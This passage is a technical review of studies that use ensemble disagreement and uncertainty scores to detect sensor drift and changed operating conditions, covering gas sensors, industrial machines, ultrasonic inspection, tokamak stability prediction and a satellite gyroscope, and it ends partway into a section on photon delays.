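In *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift*, Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen (2020) measured how the drift affects a neural network. For each batch from the third onwards, they trained a network on all earlier batches and tested it on that batch. They left out toluene because three batches contain none. The last column of the table gives their results, averaged over 30 runs.

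| Batch | Months | Measurements | Of which toluene | Network accuracy on the other five gases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 445 | 74 | – |
| 2 | 3, 4, 8–10 | 1,244 | 5 | – |
| 3 | 11–13 | 1,586 | 0 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 14–15 | 161 | 0 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 16 | 197 | 0 | 97.4% |
| 6 | 17–20 | 2,300 | 467 | 95.9% |
| 7 | 21 | 3,613 | 568 | 79.2% |
| 8 | 22–23 | 294 | 18 | 83.9% |
| 9 | 24, 30 | 470 | 101 | 89.6% |
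| 10 | 36 | 3,600 | 600 | 73.7% |

Accuracy fell by almost 17 percentage points between months 17–20 and month 21, then partly recovered. When Warner and colleagues trained networks on single batches instead, average accuracy fell as the gap between the training and test batches grew. They also mention that the experimenters deliberately exposed the sensors to interfering chemicals between batches, so the record probably contains more abrupt changes than ageing alone would cause.

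Many of the drifted readings are clearly unlike the early ones. Zheng and Paiva (2021), in *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift*, scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 in batch 1. In batch 2, the scaled values ranged from −57.8 to 2,624. They also found that subtracting each batch's average from its readings kept a simple classifier at 70–75% accuracy until batch 6, but the correction worked much less well on later batches. Much of the early drift therefore behaved like an offset in the features.

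The drift also changed the gases' positions relative to one another in the feature space. This makes the drift easier to detect from ensemble disagreement, because the members could have kept agreeing if all the gases had shifted in the same way.

### An early test of confidence under drift

Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, compared seven types of model that manufacturers often use: a deep ensemble of ten networks, a random forest of 100 decision trees, a support vector machine, a single decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a single network, and a network with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during prediction. They trained each model on about 845 measurements, a random half of the data from months 1–10. They used the other half to test performance without drift and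 months 11–36 to test it with drift. They repeated everything ten times with different random seeds.

Every model became much less accurate as the drift grew. All of them were well calibrated on the undrifted half and less well calibrated afterwards. Expected calibration error rose least for the random forest, followed by the support vector machine and the deep ensemble. The forest also showed the clearest drop in average confidence as its accuracy fell. Jourdan and colleagues concluded that an operator could use the forest's confidence to estimate its current accuracy and notice drift.

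Jourdan and colleagues tracked average confidence, not disagreement, and confidence can also fall when every member becomes unsure in the same way. They suggest as a possible explanation that the members' predictions diverge more on drifted data, but they did not measure this. Divergence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the support vector machine is a single model with no members to disagree, and its calibration held up about as well as the deep ensemble's.

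The random forest's confidence, though, may have come very close to measuring disagreement among its trees. A tree's confidence in a gas is that gas's share of the training examples in the leaf, or end point, that a measurement reaches. Jourdan and colleagues list only the settings they changed from their software's defaults, and they list no depth limit. By default, the software grows each tree until every leaf contains a single gas, so each tree gives one gas a probability of 100%. The forest's confidence is then the share of trees that vote for the winning gas. If 60 trees vote for ammonia and 40 for acetone, the confidence is 60% and 2,400 of the 4,950 pairs of trees disagree. With such trees, lower confidence on an input means that more pairs disagree.

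The forest may also have done better because trees and networks extrapolate differently. A tree only compares readings with thresholds, so an extreme reading ends in the same leaf as a moderately high one. Networks with ReLU units extrapolate in straight lines, so their raw scores can keep growing with the reading. If two gases have scores of 2 and 1, the network gives the first a probability of 73%, but if an extreme reading makes both scores ten times as large, that probability rises to 99.995%. Networks can therefore give a gas a probability near 100% on readings far outside their training range, whether or not the prediction is right. Jourdan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

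They set no threshold and counted no false alarms, so their results don't show how well an alarm would work. The averages also depend heavily on months 21 and 36, which supply 59% of the drifted measurements.

### Later work on the same data

Winter, Jourdan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*, built a drift alarm. They trained models on the first 5% of the gas data and ran them on the rest in order. A detector called ADWIN raised an alarm when the average entropy of recent predictions differed clearly from that of older ones. After each alarm, they retrained the model on the original 5% plus the most recent 1%, with correct labels for both.

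The predictions were scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. An ensemble of three networks scored 0.245 without retraining and 0.492 with an average of 50 retrainings. A single network scored 0.273 without retraining and 0.455 with an average of 36. With retraining, the ensemble's advantage was 0.037, which is about one standard deviation between runs, and the ensemble was also retrained more often. The alarm used the entropy of the average prediction, so the comparison does not test disagreement. It does show that an alarm on these data can be nearly as useful with a single network, which has no members to disagree.

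Retraining helps whenever it happens, so Winter and colleagues also checked whether the alarms came at good times. They used SWAG, a method that estimates a range of plausible weights from one training run and averages the predictions of networks drawn from that range. With 52 retrainings in each case, following the alarms gave the best score, 0.46, compared with 0.387 for even spacing and 0.38 for random timing.

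However, the procedure needed many labels. Each retraining used about 139 recent measurements with known answers, so 50 retrainings could require labels for up to half the stream. An operator who can present known gases that often could measure the error directly.

Sun, Sun and Yan (2022), in *Cross-Domain Active Learning for Electronic Nose Drift Compensation*, did compute disagreement on the San Diego data. They used the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two members' probabilities:

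H(p, q) = (1/√2)·√(Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

The distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. Two members that predict 90/10 and 10/90 are 0.63 apart, while two that predict 60/40 and 40/60 are 0.14 apart. Sun and colleagues added up this distance over all pairs of members and combined the sum with a measure of how far each measurement lay from the centre of the old data. They then requested labels for the highest-scoring measurements and updated the classifier with the newly labelled data.

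Their purpose was to choose informative measurements from data already known to have drifted. This is easier than raising an alarm, because a selection method only has to rank measurements within one drifted batch, while an alarm must also distinguish that batch from the baseline. Sun and colleagues added the distance term because they thought earlier selection methods did not account for the mismatch between old and new data.

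Lee (2026) used the dataset as an outside check in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers and uses past data to make the set large enough to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, here 90%. This guarantee can fail when conditions change. Lee trained boosted decision trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, on batches 1–6, used batches 7 and 8 to set the size of the answer sets, and tested them on batches 9 and 10. In all ten runs, the share of sets containing the correct gas fell by no more than 15 percentage points, which met the study's criterion for robustness.

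This is milder drift than Jourdan and colleagues tested. Lee's model was trained on 20 months of data from changing sensors, and the set sizes came from months 21–23. A set can also contain the correct gas along with others, so coverage can hold up even if the model's first choice is often wrong. According to Lee, such models are robust partly because they don't rely on one feature. In the gas model, the most important feature accounted for only 7.3% of total importance.

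Lee also reports a result for "ensemble disagreement", but uses the term for how much coverage on validation data varied between 50 separately trained models. Lee computed this measure, one number per task, only for eight supply-chain tasks, where its correlation with later failure was 0.452 and not statistically significant. It does not measure whether ensemble members diverge on a drifted reading. In the three worst supply-chain failures, coverage fell by more than 70 points while the predictions became more confident, so an alarm triggered by rising entropy would have missed them.

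Confident errors also occur in the gas data. Zheng and Paiva trained a classifier on batch 1, had it label later measurements, and retrained it on the labels it assigned with at least 99% confidence. The retrained classifier did worse than one they did not retrain, apparently because retraining reinforced its errors. They used a single model, so the result does not show whether an ensemble's members would have made the same confident errors.

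### An ensemble for indoor air

In *Robust Indoor Air Quality Monitoring* (2024), Goodarzi, Arendes and colleagues at Saarland University tested an ensemble of convolutional networks, which pick out local patterns in a signal, as a drift detector. The ensemble detected gas conditions outside the intended range with an AUROC of 0.93. It detected drift with an AUROC of 0.95 six weeks after calibration and 0.99 after ten weeks. The group also studied industrial machines in *Robust Distribution-Aware Ensemble Learning for Multi-Sensor Systems* (2025).

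An AUROC of 0.99 is strong separation after a short period, and the increase from week six to week ten is consistent with gradual change. But the published abstract attributes the detection to the ensemble without defining the score, so the result supports ensemble-based detection without showing that disagreement was the signal.

The AUROC also measures how well the score separates two groups of readings, not how much worse the predictions became. Both unusual gases and drifting sensors raise the score, so a technician cannot tell from a high score alone whether to ventilate the room or recalibrate the sensor.

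### When the gas changes with the calendar

Drift is hard to study if the samples also change over time. Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, found this problem in another widely used gas dataset, which contains 18,000 recordings of ten gases by 72 sensors in a wind tunnel over 16 months. They discovered from the times in the file names that the gases were recorded in separate blocks, sometimes weeks or months apart, so each gas coincided with a particular state of the drifting sensors.

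To measure the effect, Dennler and colleagues trained a classifier on the first tenth of a second of each recording. It identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy, even though the gas was not released until 20 seconds into the recording. The classifier had learned to distinguish recordings by when they were made. Subtracting each sensor's initial reading, a standard correction, reduced accuracy at the start of the recording to chance. But five seconds in, still before the release, accuracy was again clearly above chance, because the sensors also drifted within each recording in a way that depended on the date.

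Dennler and colleagues then selected three gases recorded close together in time and excluded the sensor most affected by drift. When they subtracted the initial reading, accuracy stayed near the 33% expected by chance until the gas was released, then rose to slightly above 60%. They identified 17 publications that may have overstated their accuracy because of this problem. Their co-author Jordi Fonollosa had helped record the original data.

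Such a confound could mislead an ensemble monitor in two ways. If the test recordings come from the same blocks as the training recordings, the members may agree because they all rely on signs of the block, which makes the baseline disagreement misleadingly low. If the sensors later drift into a state that resembles the block in which acetone was recorded, every member may classify any gas as acetone.

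The San Diego record is better in this respect, since Fonollosa and colleagues describe injecting the gases in random order. But the mix of gases still changed between batches. Of the 79 toluene measurements from the first ten months, 74 come from months 1–2, so a model trained on those ten months could partly recognize toluene by the early state of the sensors. Researchers also can't repeat the test on readings from before the gas arrived, because the dataset contains extracted features but no raw signals, as Wörner and colleagues point out.

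The changing mix of gases can also cause a false alarm. Suppose an ensemble's disagreement averages 0.40 on toluene, which had few training examples, and 0.05 on the other gases. There is no toluene in months 11–16, so the monthly average is 0.05. In months 17–20, toluene makes up 20% of the measurements, and the average more than doubles to 0.12, even though the sensors in this example have not changed.

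Dennler and colleagues recommend presenting a reference gas at short intervals and randomizing the order of the other gases. If that isn't practical, experimenters should record each gas in several separate blocks and test models on blocks not used for training. Wörner and colleagues recorded a newer dataset with 62 sensors over 12 months and measured all their samples in the same order on every measurement day. This lets researchers compare the same sample across months, but drift within a day is still confounded with sample identity. *Lab Calibrations of MOS Gas Sensors*, a dataset from Saarland University, contains two laboratory calibrations of the same sensors, made a year apart.

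### Evidence for a warning of slow ageing

Real gas sensors drifted enough to make every tested model less accurate, and some models became more uncertain at the same time. Winter and colleagues also found that such a rise in uncertainty can help decide when to retrain. The evidence that disagreement between ensemble members rose is indirect. It is strongest for the random forest, where confidence probably fell because the trees' votes were split. For deep ensembles, disagreement is a plausible explanation for the higher uncertainty, but neither Jourdan and colleagues nor Winter and colleagues found that an ensemble of networks had a clear advantage over all the single models.

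The San Diego data would allow a more direct test. Months 21 and 36 contain at least 360 measurements of every gas, and an extended version of the dataset lists the concentrations. One could train an ensemble on the early months and compare its disagreement on, say, ammonia at 100 parts per million in held-out early data, month 21 and month 36. Fixing the gas and concentration would rule out a change in the mix as the cause of any rise in disagreement. Comparing that rise with the increase in errors, and with the entropy of a single network, would show whether the extra members improve the warning. The deliberate contamination between batches would still make it difficult to attribute the result to ageing alone.

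## New operating conditions in industrial machines and a fusion reactor

In the San Diego experiment, the sensors aged while the researchers controlled the gases. In a factory, either the sensors or what they measure can change. Unusual readings may mean that the machine has worn, someone has raised its load, or a sensor has failed. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) treats a degraded sensor and a new environment as different kinds of shift, because applying every remedy after every alarm would be wasteful. An ensemble is therefore more useful if its disagreement also helps identify the cause of a change.

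### Six tests on industrial machines

The Saarland University group that built the indoor-air ensemble studied machines in *Robust Distribution-Aware Ensemble Learning for Multi-Sensor Systems*, using five public datasets. One follows electromechanical axes from new to nearly worn out, and another records faults in a hydraulic rig. The third contains ultrasonic measurements of damage in a carbon-fibre plate, and the last two contain vibration recordings from healthy and faulty bearings. The hydraulic data are used for two tasks, judging the state of a valve and of an accumulator (a vessel that stores fluid under pressure), so there are six tasks in all.

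Nobody had designed these datasets for studying changed conditions, so for each task the group trained on one condition and held out all the others as shifted conditions. In the hydraulic tasks, they trained on data recorded with the cooler at full performance and tested on data recorded with it at 20% and 3%.

The group tried 100 network designs for each sensor signal and kept the five that did best on validation data. The hydraulic rig has 17 signals, so its ensemble has 85 networks. Each network gives probabilities for four classes, so one reading produces 340 numbers. The shift score is the distance from these numbers to the closest set of outputs the ensemble gave on training data.

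This score can rise without any disagreement. If two networks always favoured one class strongly during training and both now output 50/50, they agree, but their outputs are far from anything in the training data. Disagreement can also occur without raising the score. A network that reads a poor sensor may often disagree with the others, and that pattern does not raise the score once the training data contain it. The group also tried the plain variance across the networks' outputs, but reported the result only as an average over all six tasks.

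Each network sees only one signal, so drift in one physical sensor would leave most of the 85 networks unaffected. The outputs of the affected networks would then differ from the rest, which should make a single failing sensor easy to notice. The group did not test this, since all the shifts they studied came from the machine or its operating conditions.

### AUROC and the false-positive rate

The ensemble reached an average AUROC of about 90%. For example, suppose four normal readings have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four shifted readings have scores of 3.5, 5, 6 and 7. The shifted reading has the higher score in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of one normal and one shifted reading, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 94%. AUROC is calculated without an alarm threshold, so it doesn't measure how many alarms an operator would get.

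The second figure, an average false-positive rate of about 20%, does involve a threshold. The group set the threshold so that 95% of normal readings were accepted as normal, then measured what share of shifted readings were accepted too. A "positive" here is a reading accepted as normal, so a false positive is a missed change.

An operator who takes 100 normal readings a day would therefore get about 5 false alarms a day. The 20% false-positive rate applies only after conditions change, when about 20 of every 100 shifted readings would pass unnoticed. Many engineers instead call an alarm a positive. Under that convention, a 20% false-positive rate at 95% detection would mean about 20 false alarms a day.

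Results differ widely between the tasks, which the averages do not show. The table also gives the expected number of alarms and the AUROC of a much simpler method, which compares the mean, variance and two other statistics of each signal with those of the training data.

| Task | What changed | AUROC | Shifted readings that passed | Alarms per 100 shifted readings | AUROC of simple statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
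| Electromechanical axis | The device | 100% | 0% | 100 | 82.3% |
| Hydraulic accumulator | Cooler performance | 100% | 0% | 100 | 99.4% |
| Hydraulic valve | Cooler performance | 100% | 0% | 100 | 100% |
| Carbon-fibre plate | Position of the damage | 75.7% | 61.7% | 38 | 54.8% |
| Bearings, Paderborn | Speed, torque or force | 92.0% | 21.7% | 78 | 69.1% |
| Bearings, Case Western | Motor load | 81.8% | 45.1% | 55 | 79.2% |

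Even on the plate, a lasting change would raise the daily count from about 5 alarms to about 38. An operator who watched the count would notice the increase, even though most individual readings passed. On the hydraulic rig, the simple statistics did almost as well as 85 networks. The ensemble's advantage was clearest on the axes, the plate and the Paderborn bearings.

Some of the detected changes greatly reduced accuracy. On unfamiliar axes, it fell from nearly 100% to around 10%, worse than guessing among five levels of wear. On the plate, it ranged from almost 50% to 100%, depending on where the damage was. If the ensemble still classifies every reading correctly after a change, treating those readings as normal does no harm, but the group's method counts them as missed changes.

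The group also compared the ensemble with standard scores from the best single network, which failed to flag roughly 90% of shifted readings on average. Because a single network uses only one signal and the ensemble uses all of them, the comparison does not separate the benefit of extra members from the benefit of extra sensors.

### Rejecting bad ultrasonic data

Inspectors measure corrosion inside a metal wall by sending in an ultrasonic pulse and recording the echo. In *Self- and Domain-Awareness for Machine Learning in NDE and SHM*, Fakih, Wilcox and colleagues built an ensemble that estimates the wall's average thickness from the echo and rejects recordings on which its members differ too much. Unlike the Saarland study, this one uses disagreement itself as the score, calculated as the standard deviation of the members' thickness estimates.

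The members share one design and differ only in their random starts. Fakih and colleagues first trained 250 networks for each of 16 designs. Larger networks were more accurate and agreed more closely up to a certain size. Beyond that size, errors and disagreement jumped, and results varied between two similar test sets. The team chose the best design below that size. Fourteen members were enough to keep the error under the required 0.15 mm, but the team used 300 for the rejection test.

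Fakih and colleagues used 12,415 simulated echoes. They counted a recording as out-of-distribution if the wall's roughness or thickness was outside the training range. Disagreement and error were both much larger on recordings far outside that range, and they proposed rejecting any recording for which the ensemble's predictions had a standard deviation of 0.1 mm or more. They chose this limit by eye from a plot that included the out-of-distribution recordings. They acknowledge that an engineer would normally train on all the available data and have no such recordings left for choosing a limit.

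The check is meant to catch bad input data, but the test included unusual walls and no faulty equipment. If the clock that times the echoes ran 5% fast, the echo from a 10 mm wall would look almost like one from a 10.5 mm wall, which is well inside the required range of 5 to 16 mm. The ensemble members could then agree closely on an answer that is wrong by more than three times the permitted error. The check would be more likely to catch a cracked probe that distorted the echo's shape.

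### From Alcator C-Mod to SPARC

A tokamak is a fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold hot plasma in a ring. If the plasma is tall and narrow, it tends to move up or down towards the wall, and the growth rate measures how fast this displacement grows. At a rate of 100 per second, a small displacement becomes 2.7 times as large in 10 milliseconds. A physics program takes about three minutes to calculate the rate, while the neural network in *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* takes 35 milliseconds on one processor core.

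The team trained the network on 10,162 plasma states from Alcator C-Mod, a tokamak at MIT, and 8,734 simulated states for SPARC, a newer device that shapes the plasma more strongly. The ensemble's five networks disagreed more on states farther from the training data, and their average error was about six times as large in the quarter of cases with the most disagreement as in the quarter with the least. Part of that difference may reflect the size of the growth rates, which range from 5 to 1,200 per second, since larger rates allow larger errors and larger differences between networks.

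A separate test imitated the move to a new machine. The team trained on C-Mod alone and tested on SPARC states whose summary parameters, such as plasma current and elongation, overlapped with C-Mod's. They flagged a state if the ensemble's disagreement on it exceeded twice the validation average.

| Training data | Average error (per second) | Average disagreement (per second) | States flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
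| C-Mod only | 18.7 | 24.3 | 67% |
| C-Mod and SPARC | 8.1 | 7.6 | 12% |

Disagreement rose about threefold when the error more than doubled. A range check on the summary parameters would probably have passed most of these states, because the team had selected them for overlap in those parameters. The networks also take in the coil currents and the magnetic fields on a fine grid, and the two machines differ in their walls and coils. The result is good evidence that disagreement can reveal a new machine, although a third of the states went unflagged.

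Disagreement was less reliable for estimating how wrong a prediction might be. When the network was trained on both machines, intervals meant to contain the correct answer 90% of the time did so for 89.2% of C-Mod states, but for only 81.4% of the SPARC states with the most extreme shapes or pressures. The team also used the network as an alarm for dangerous states, those with growth rates above 100 per second. It missed 5.8% of these on SPARC, and 11% of the missed states showed little disagreement, below 1.8 times the validation average. The team concludes that the network can't be the only safety barrier.

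The transfer to SPARC could be tested only on simulated states because there were no measured data. The physics program supplied the growth rates treated as correct for both machines, so the errors show how well the networks copy that program. If the program is wrong about real SPARC plasmas, all five ensemble members will have learned the same mistake and may agree on it.

Input processing could also hide sensor drift from the networks. Before they run, other software fits a physically consistent plasma state to the magnetic sensor readings. In the two-thermometer example, this would be like averaging readings of 12 and 10 and giving the members 11 and 11. The members would agree, but both inputs would be off by 1. The mismatch between the raw readings and the fitted state would still reveal the fault, so a sensor monitor should use the raw readings.

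### Did the machine change or the sensor?

Yong, Fathy and Brintrup (2021), in *Bayesian Autoencoders for Drift Detection in Industrial Environments*, tried to tell a changed machine from a faulty sensor. They call the first real drift and the second virtual drift. (The concept-drift literature uses these terms differently, for relation change and input shift.)

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short summary and then reconstructs the input from that summary. After training on readings from a healthy machine, it reconstructs similar readings well and unusual ones poorly. Yong and colleagues used an ensemble of ten autoencoders. The variance of the ten reconstructions gives an epistemic score, and the noise that the members predict gives an aleatoric score. Ideally, a changed machine would mainly raise the epistemic score, because its state is new, and a noisy sensor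 would mainly raise the aleatoric score.

They tested this on data from a hydraulic rig. They used recordings with a degraded cooler as real drift and created virtual drift by adding noise or an offset to one sensor's readings. On average, the scores rose in both cases, so a rise alone did not identify the cause. But the aleatoric score did not rise when they added sensor noise, although it seemed best suited to that case.

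A likely reason is that the aleatoric score is itself a prediction. Each member learns from the training data which inputs tend to be noisy. If a sensor was always quiet during training, the members had no examples of its noisy readings to learn from. When it becomes noisy, they may treat the noise as an unfamiliar machine state, which raises their disagreement instead of the aleatoric score.

Yong and colleagues support the separation with a scatter plot of the scores, in which the two kinds of drift tend to occupy different areas. They did not set a boundary and count how many new cases fell on the wrong side, so the error rate of such a diagnosis is unknown. They also changed only one sensor at a time. Drift in several sensors at once would be a harder test because it would look more like a change in the machine.

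No choice of scores can always distinguish instrument drift from a real change in operating conditions. Suppose thermometers at either end of an oil pipe always matched during training. Readings of 12 and 10 could then mean that the first thermometer has drifted or that the oil now cools on its way through the pipe. The inputs are the same either way, so an engineer needs further information, such as a reading from a third sensor or a check against a known standard.

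*Bayesian autoencoders with uncertainty quantification* (2022) uses the two kinds of uncertainty to judge how far to trust a warning that a reading is abnormal. The predictions that remain after setting aside the uncertain cases are more accurate. The uncertainty estimates help an operator decide which warnings to check first, but they don't identify the cause.

### Using several tests to locate a fault

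Engineers can often tell sensor faults from machine faults by comparing several tests that rely on different sensors. Suppose flow meters A, B and C stand in that order along a pipe and normally agree. If meter B fails, it stops matching A and C, which still match each other. If the pipe leaks between A and B, meter A stops matching B and C, which still match each other. An engineer can use this difference to tell a fault in meter B from a leak. However, a fault in meter A produces the same pattern as a leak between A and B, so telling the two apart would take another sensor.

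Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, combined this approach with ensembles. In each of their tests, an ensemble trained on fault-free data predicts one signal from others. The test raises an alarm if the measured value differs from the prediction by more than 2.576 times the predicted standard deviation, which should happen 1% of the time when there is no fault. If the ensemble's members disagree more than they did on almost all the training data, the test gives no verdict, because the prediction is unreliable.

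The method was tested on a simulated pair of water tanks, the exhaust system of a heavy truck and the air supply of a car engine. The faults included failed sensors, leaks and blockages. Three versions of the method were compared. The first always gave a verdict, the second withheld it when disagreement was high, and the third withheld it when a one-class support vector machine classified the inputs as unusual. The support vector machine draws a boundary around the training inputs, and the third version needs no ensemble to decide when to withhold a verdict.

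| System | Reason for withholding a verdict | Alarms for faults the test should ignore | Missed faults per test | Error in the final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | None | 9.1% | 23.0% | 3.50% |
| | Disagreement | 2.2% | 43.8% | 1.13% |
| | Input boundary | 1.8% | 45.0% | 0.94% |
| Truck exhaust | None | 4.7% | 64.0% | 3.27% |
| | Disagreement | 4.0% | 72.9% | 2.90% |
| | Input boundary | 3.2% | 66.2% | 2.51% |
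| Engine air supply | None | 0.7% | 58.0% | 0.80% |
| | Disagreement | 0.4% | 67.3% | 0.66% |
| | Input boundary | 0.7% | 64.3% | 0.95% |

Withholding verdicts reduced misleading alarms but made individual tests miss more faults. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that both new operating conditions and real faults produce unfamiliar inputs, so the check discards some of each. The final diagnosis, which combines all the tests, still improved in all three systems because harmless anomalies outnumbered the lost signs of faults. They caution that the reverse could be true of other data. For the tanks, the combined system missed a fault 16.8% of the time with the disagreement check and 15.1% without it. The difference was much larger for single tests.

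This method suppresses an alarm when disagreement is high. An operator who wants to detect failing sensors should therefore also count how often the tests are inconclusive, since a sudden increase may be the first sign of a fault.

Mohammadi and colleagues also point out that disagreement may stay low when the change affects an input that had little influence on the predictions during training. If no member relies on a sensor, that sensor can fail without affecting the predictions or the disagreement. The predictions stay correct, but the maintenance crew gets no warning. The input boundary covers every sensor equally, and it gave the better final diagnosis for the tanks and the truck. It becomes less reliable as the number of inputs grows, and the ensemble did better on the engine, which has many interacting signals.

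## Simulated damage to a spacecraft gyroscope and a photon detector

Most of the industrial tests compared one healthy condition with one or two changed ones. In a simulation, an experimenter can add damage at several known levels to the same clean readings and measure the disagreement at each level. Two 2026 studies did this, one for a satellite's gyroscope and one for a detector that times single photons.

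### Gyroscope bias and star trackers

A gyroscope measures how fast a spacecraft is turning, and onboard software adds up these rates to work out which way the craft points. A small offset in the measured rate, called a bias, therefore causes a growing error in direction. A bias of 0.0025 degrees per second adds up to an error of about 29 degrees in 3.24 hours. The bias also drifts slowly, for example with temperature.

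Star trackers compensate for this. These cameras find the craft's orientation from the stars, so their errors do not accumulate, but their readings are noisier and less frequent. They also need calibration. *Compensating Star-Trackers Misalignments with Adaptive Multi-Model Estimation* (2026) describes a method that estimates in flight how far a tracker's mounting angle differs from the assumed one. In simulations, the method found misalignments to within arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree).

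De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation*, studied a simulated satellite whose software combines readings from a gyroscope and two star trackers. They left that software unchanged and placed a neural network in front of it. The network takes one second of readings (eight time steps) from these sensors, with the star trackers' orientations converted into rates of turn. It predicts the gyroscope's error on each of three axes, and the system subtracts the predicted error from the gyroscope's readings.

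The team trained the network on 40 of 100 simulated recordings, each 3.24 hours long. On undamaged test data, the network reduced the average error from 0.0066 to 0.0006 degrees per second, while subtracting the average bias reduced it only to 0.0034. To measure disagreement, the team trained five copies of the network from different random seeds and calculated the variance of their corrections. Each copy also predicts a noise variance, which the team used to estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

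Even the undamaged recordings contain drift. The direction calculated from the gyroscope alone was off by 27 to 31 degrees at the end of every recording. The baseline therefore includes the gyroscope's usual drift, which the members had learned to correct, and the experiment tests how they respond to further damage.

### Three levels of damage

De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues combined five kinds of damage at three levels.

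| Damage | Sensors affected | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise (strength) | Gyroscope and star trackers | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Vibration (scale) | Gyroscope and star trackers | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Bias step (scale) | Gyroscope | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Steady drift (per second) | Gyroscope | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Frozen readings (duration) | Star trackers | 2 s | 5 s | 15 s |

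In correlated noise, each error includes part of the previous one, so the reading wanders instead of jumping independently. The vibration is a sum of sine waves with frequencies between 0.5 and 3.8 cycles per second. During a freeze, a star tracker repeats its last value, as it might after losing track of the stars.

The noise, vibration and bias values have no stated units, so an engineer can't compare them with the gyroscope's normal error in degrees per second. A higher damage level also does not always mean more damage in the one-second window the network receives. A window in the middle of a 2-second freeze looks like one in the middle of a 15-second freeze, and the longer freeze only affects more windows. Drift accumulates over time. If the drift and the bias step use the same scale, the low-level drift equals the low-level step after 50 seconds, and after a few minutes a low-level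 reading carries more bias than a high-level reading did at the start.

### Disagreement and predicted noise

On undamaged data, the members' disagreement was low and varied little. It rose with each level of damage, and its values at different levels overlapped only slightly. The predicted noise variance also rose, but its values overlapped much more, so disagreement was the better score for telling damaged readings from undamaged ones.

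The team also expressed the noise estimate as an entropy and saw less separation than in the variance. But the entropy of a normal distribution is ½ log(2πeσ²), which depends only on the variance σ² and increases with it. So on any one axis, both scores rank the readings in the same order, and a threshold on either would work equally well.

On undamaged data, the predicted noise was about the right size. One predicted standard deviation covered 63.8% of the errors, against an ideal of 68%, and two covered 94.8%, against an ideal of 95%. On damaged data, the predicted standard deviations were too large for the measured errors.

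The choice of target may explain part of this excess caution. De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues describe leaving the target corrections unchanged when they added the damage. Suppose a gyroscope reads 0.010 too high and an added bias step increases the error to 0.015. The reading now needs a correction of 0.015, but the target is still 0.010. A network that predicts 0.010 gets a perfect score and leaves an error of 0.005 in the corrected rate. If it also predicts an uncertainty of 0.005, that uncertainty looks too large when compared with the error against the target, but it is about right for the error in the corrected rate.

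For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show whether disagreement rose with the error that matters to the spacecraft. The team says it was testing awareness of uncertainty, not accuracy, and it didn't run the corrected readings through the satellite's software. A rise in disagreement with the dose isn't enough to show this, since the ensemble Vakalis tested ranked errors well only near its training conditions.

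The team gives no alarm threshold, detection rate or delay. Even a small overlap between damaged and undamaged readings could cause many false alarms, because the network is meant to make eight predictions a second, or 28,800 an hour. If 0.1% of undamaged readings exceeded the threshold, there would be about 29 false alarms an hour. An operator could require several high readings in a row, but the error in direction would keep growing during the wait.

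### Conflicting accounts of the training

De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues state that they did not train on the damaged data, but later in the same part of the paper they state that they retrained the ensembles with the damage. The two statements have very different consequences for a drift warning.

If the members learned only from undamaged recordings, their disagreement rose because the readings were unfamiliar, and an operator could hope for the same response to a new fault in orbit. If the members had already trained on the damage, unfamiliarity doesn't explain the disagreement, but noisier training data may have left them less tightly constrained. If the team trained a separate ensemble for each level of damage, the results come from ensembles with different baselines and don't show how any one of them responds as damage increases.

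The abstract and conclusion both describe training on undamaged data, so the sentence about retraining may be a mistake. Until the team clarifies this, the result is only tentative evidence that disagreement can warn of new damage.

### The unknown effect of bias drift

Because each level combined all five kinds of damage, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of bias drift. The noise might account for the whole result. In the two-thermometer example, the variance between members grew with the square of the noise's standard deviation. If the same held here, raising the noise from 0.05 to 0.20 would multiply the variance by 16, even if the members did not respond to the bias.

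Bias drift could well affect disagreement less than noise does, since Young's formula gives no disagreement when a shifted reading stays within the span of the training data. Whether a biased gyroscope reading stays within that span depends on how the ensemble members use the star trackers, which the team included so that the network could compare their rates with the gyroscope's. If the members make that comparison, a mismatch absent from the training data may make them disagree.

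However, the star trackers contributed almost nothing to the predictions at any level of damage. The team found this with integrated gradients, which divides a prediction into contributions from each input. The network relied mainly on the gyroscope, especially its y-axis. A network that uses only the gyroscope can mistake an added bias for a slightly faster turn, and all five ensemble members may make the same mistake. The team suggests a dedicated test of whether the star-tracker data are redundant or the network really does not depend on them. Applying each kind of damage separately would answer the question about bias drift more directly.

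### Estimating detuning from photon delays

The photon study deals with a simpler system, such as an atom with two energy levels in a laser beam. The laser lifts the atom to its upper level, and the atom emits a photon when it falls back. It then takes time to reach the upper level again, so two photons rarely arrive close together. The pattern of delays between photons depends on the detuning, Δ, which is the difference between the atom's natural frequency and the laser's, and the Rabi frequency, Ω, which describes how strongly the laser drives the atom.

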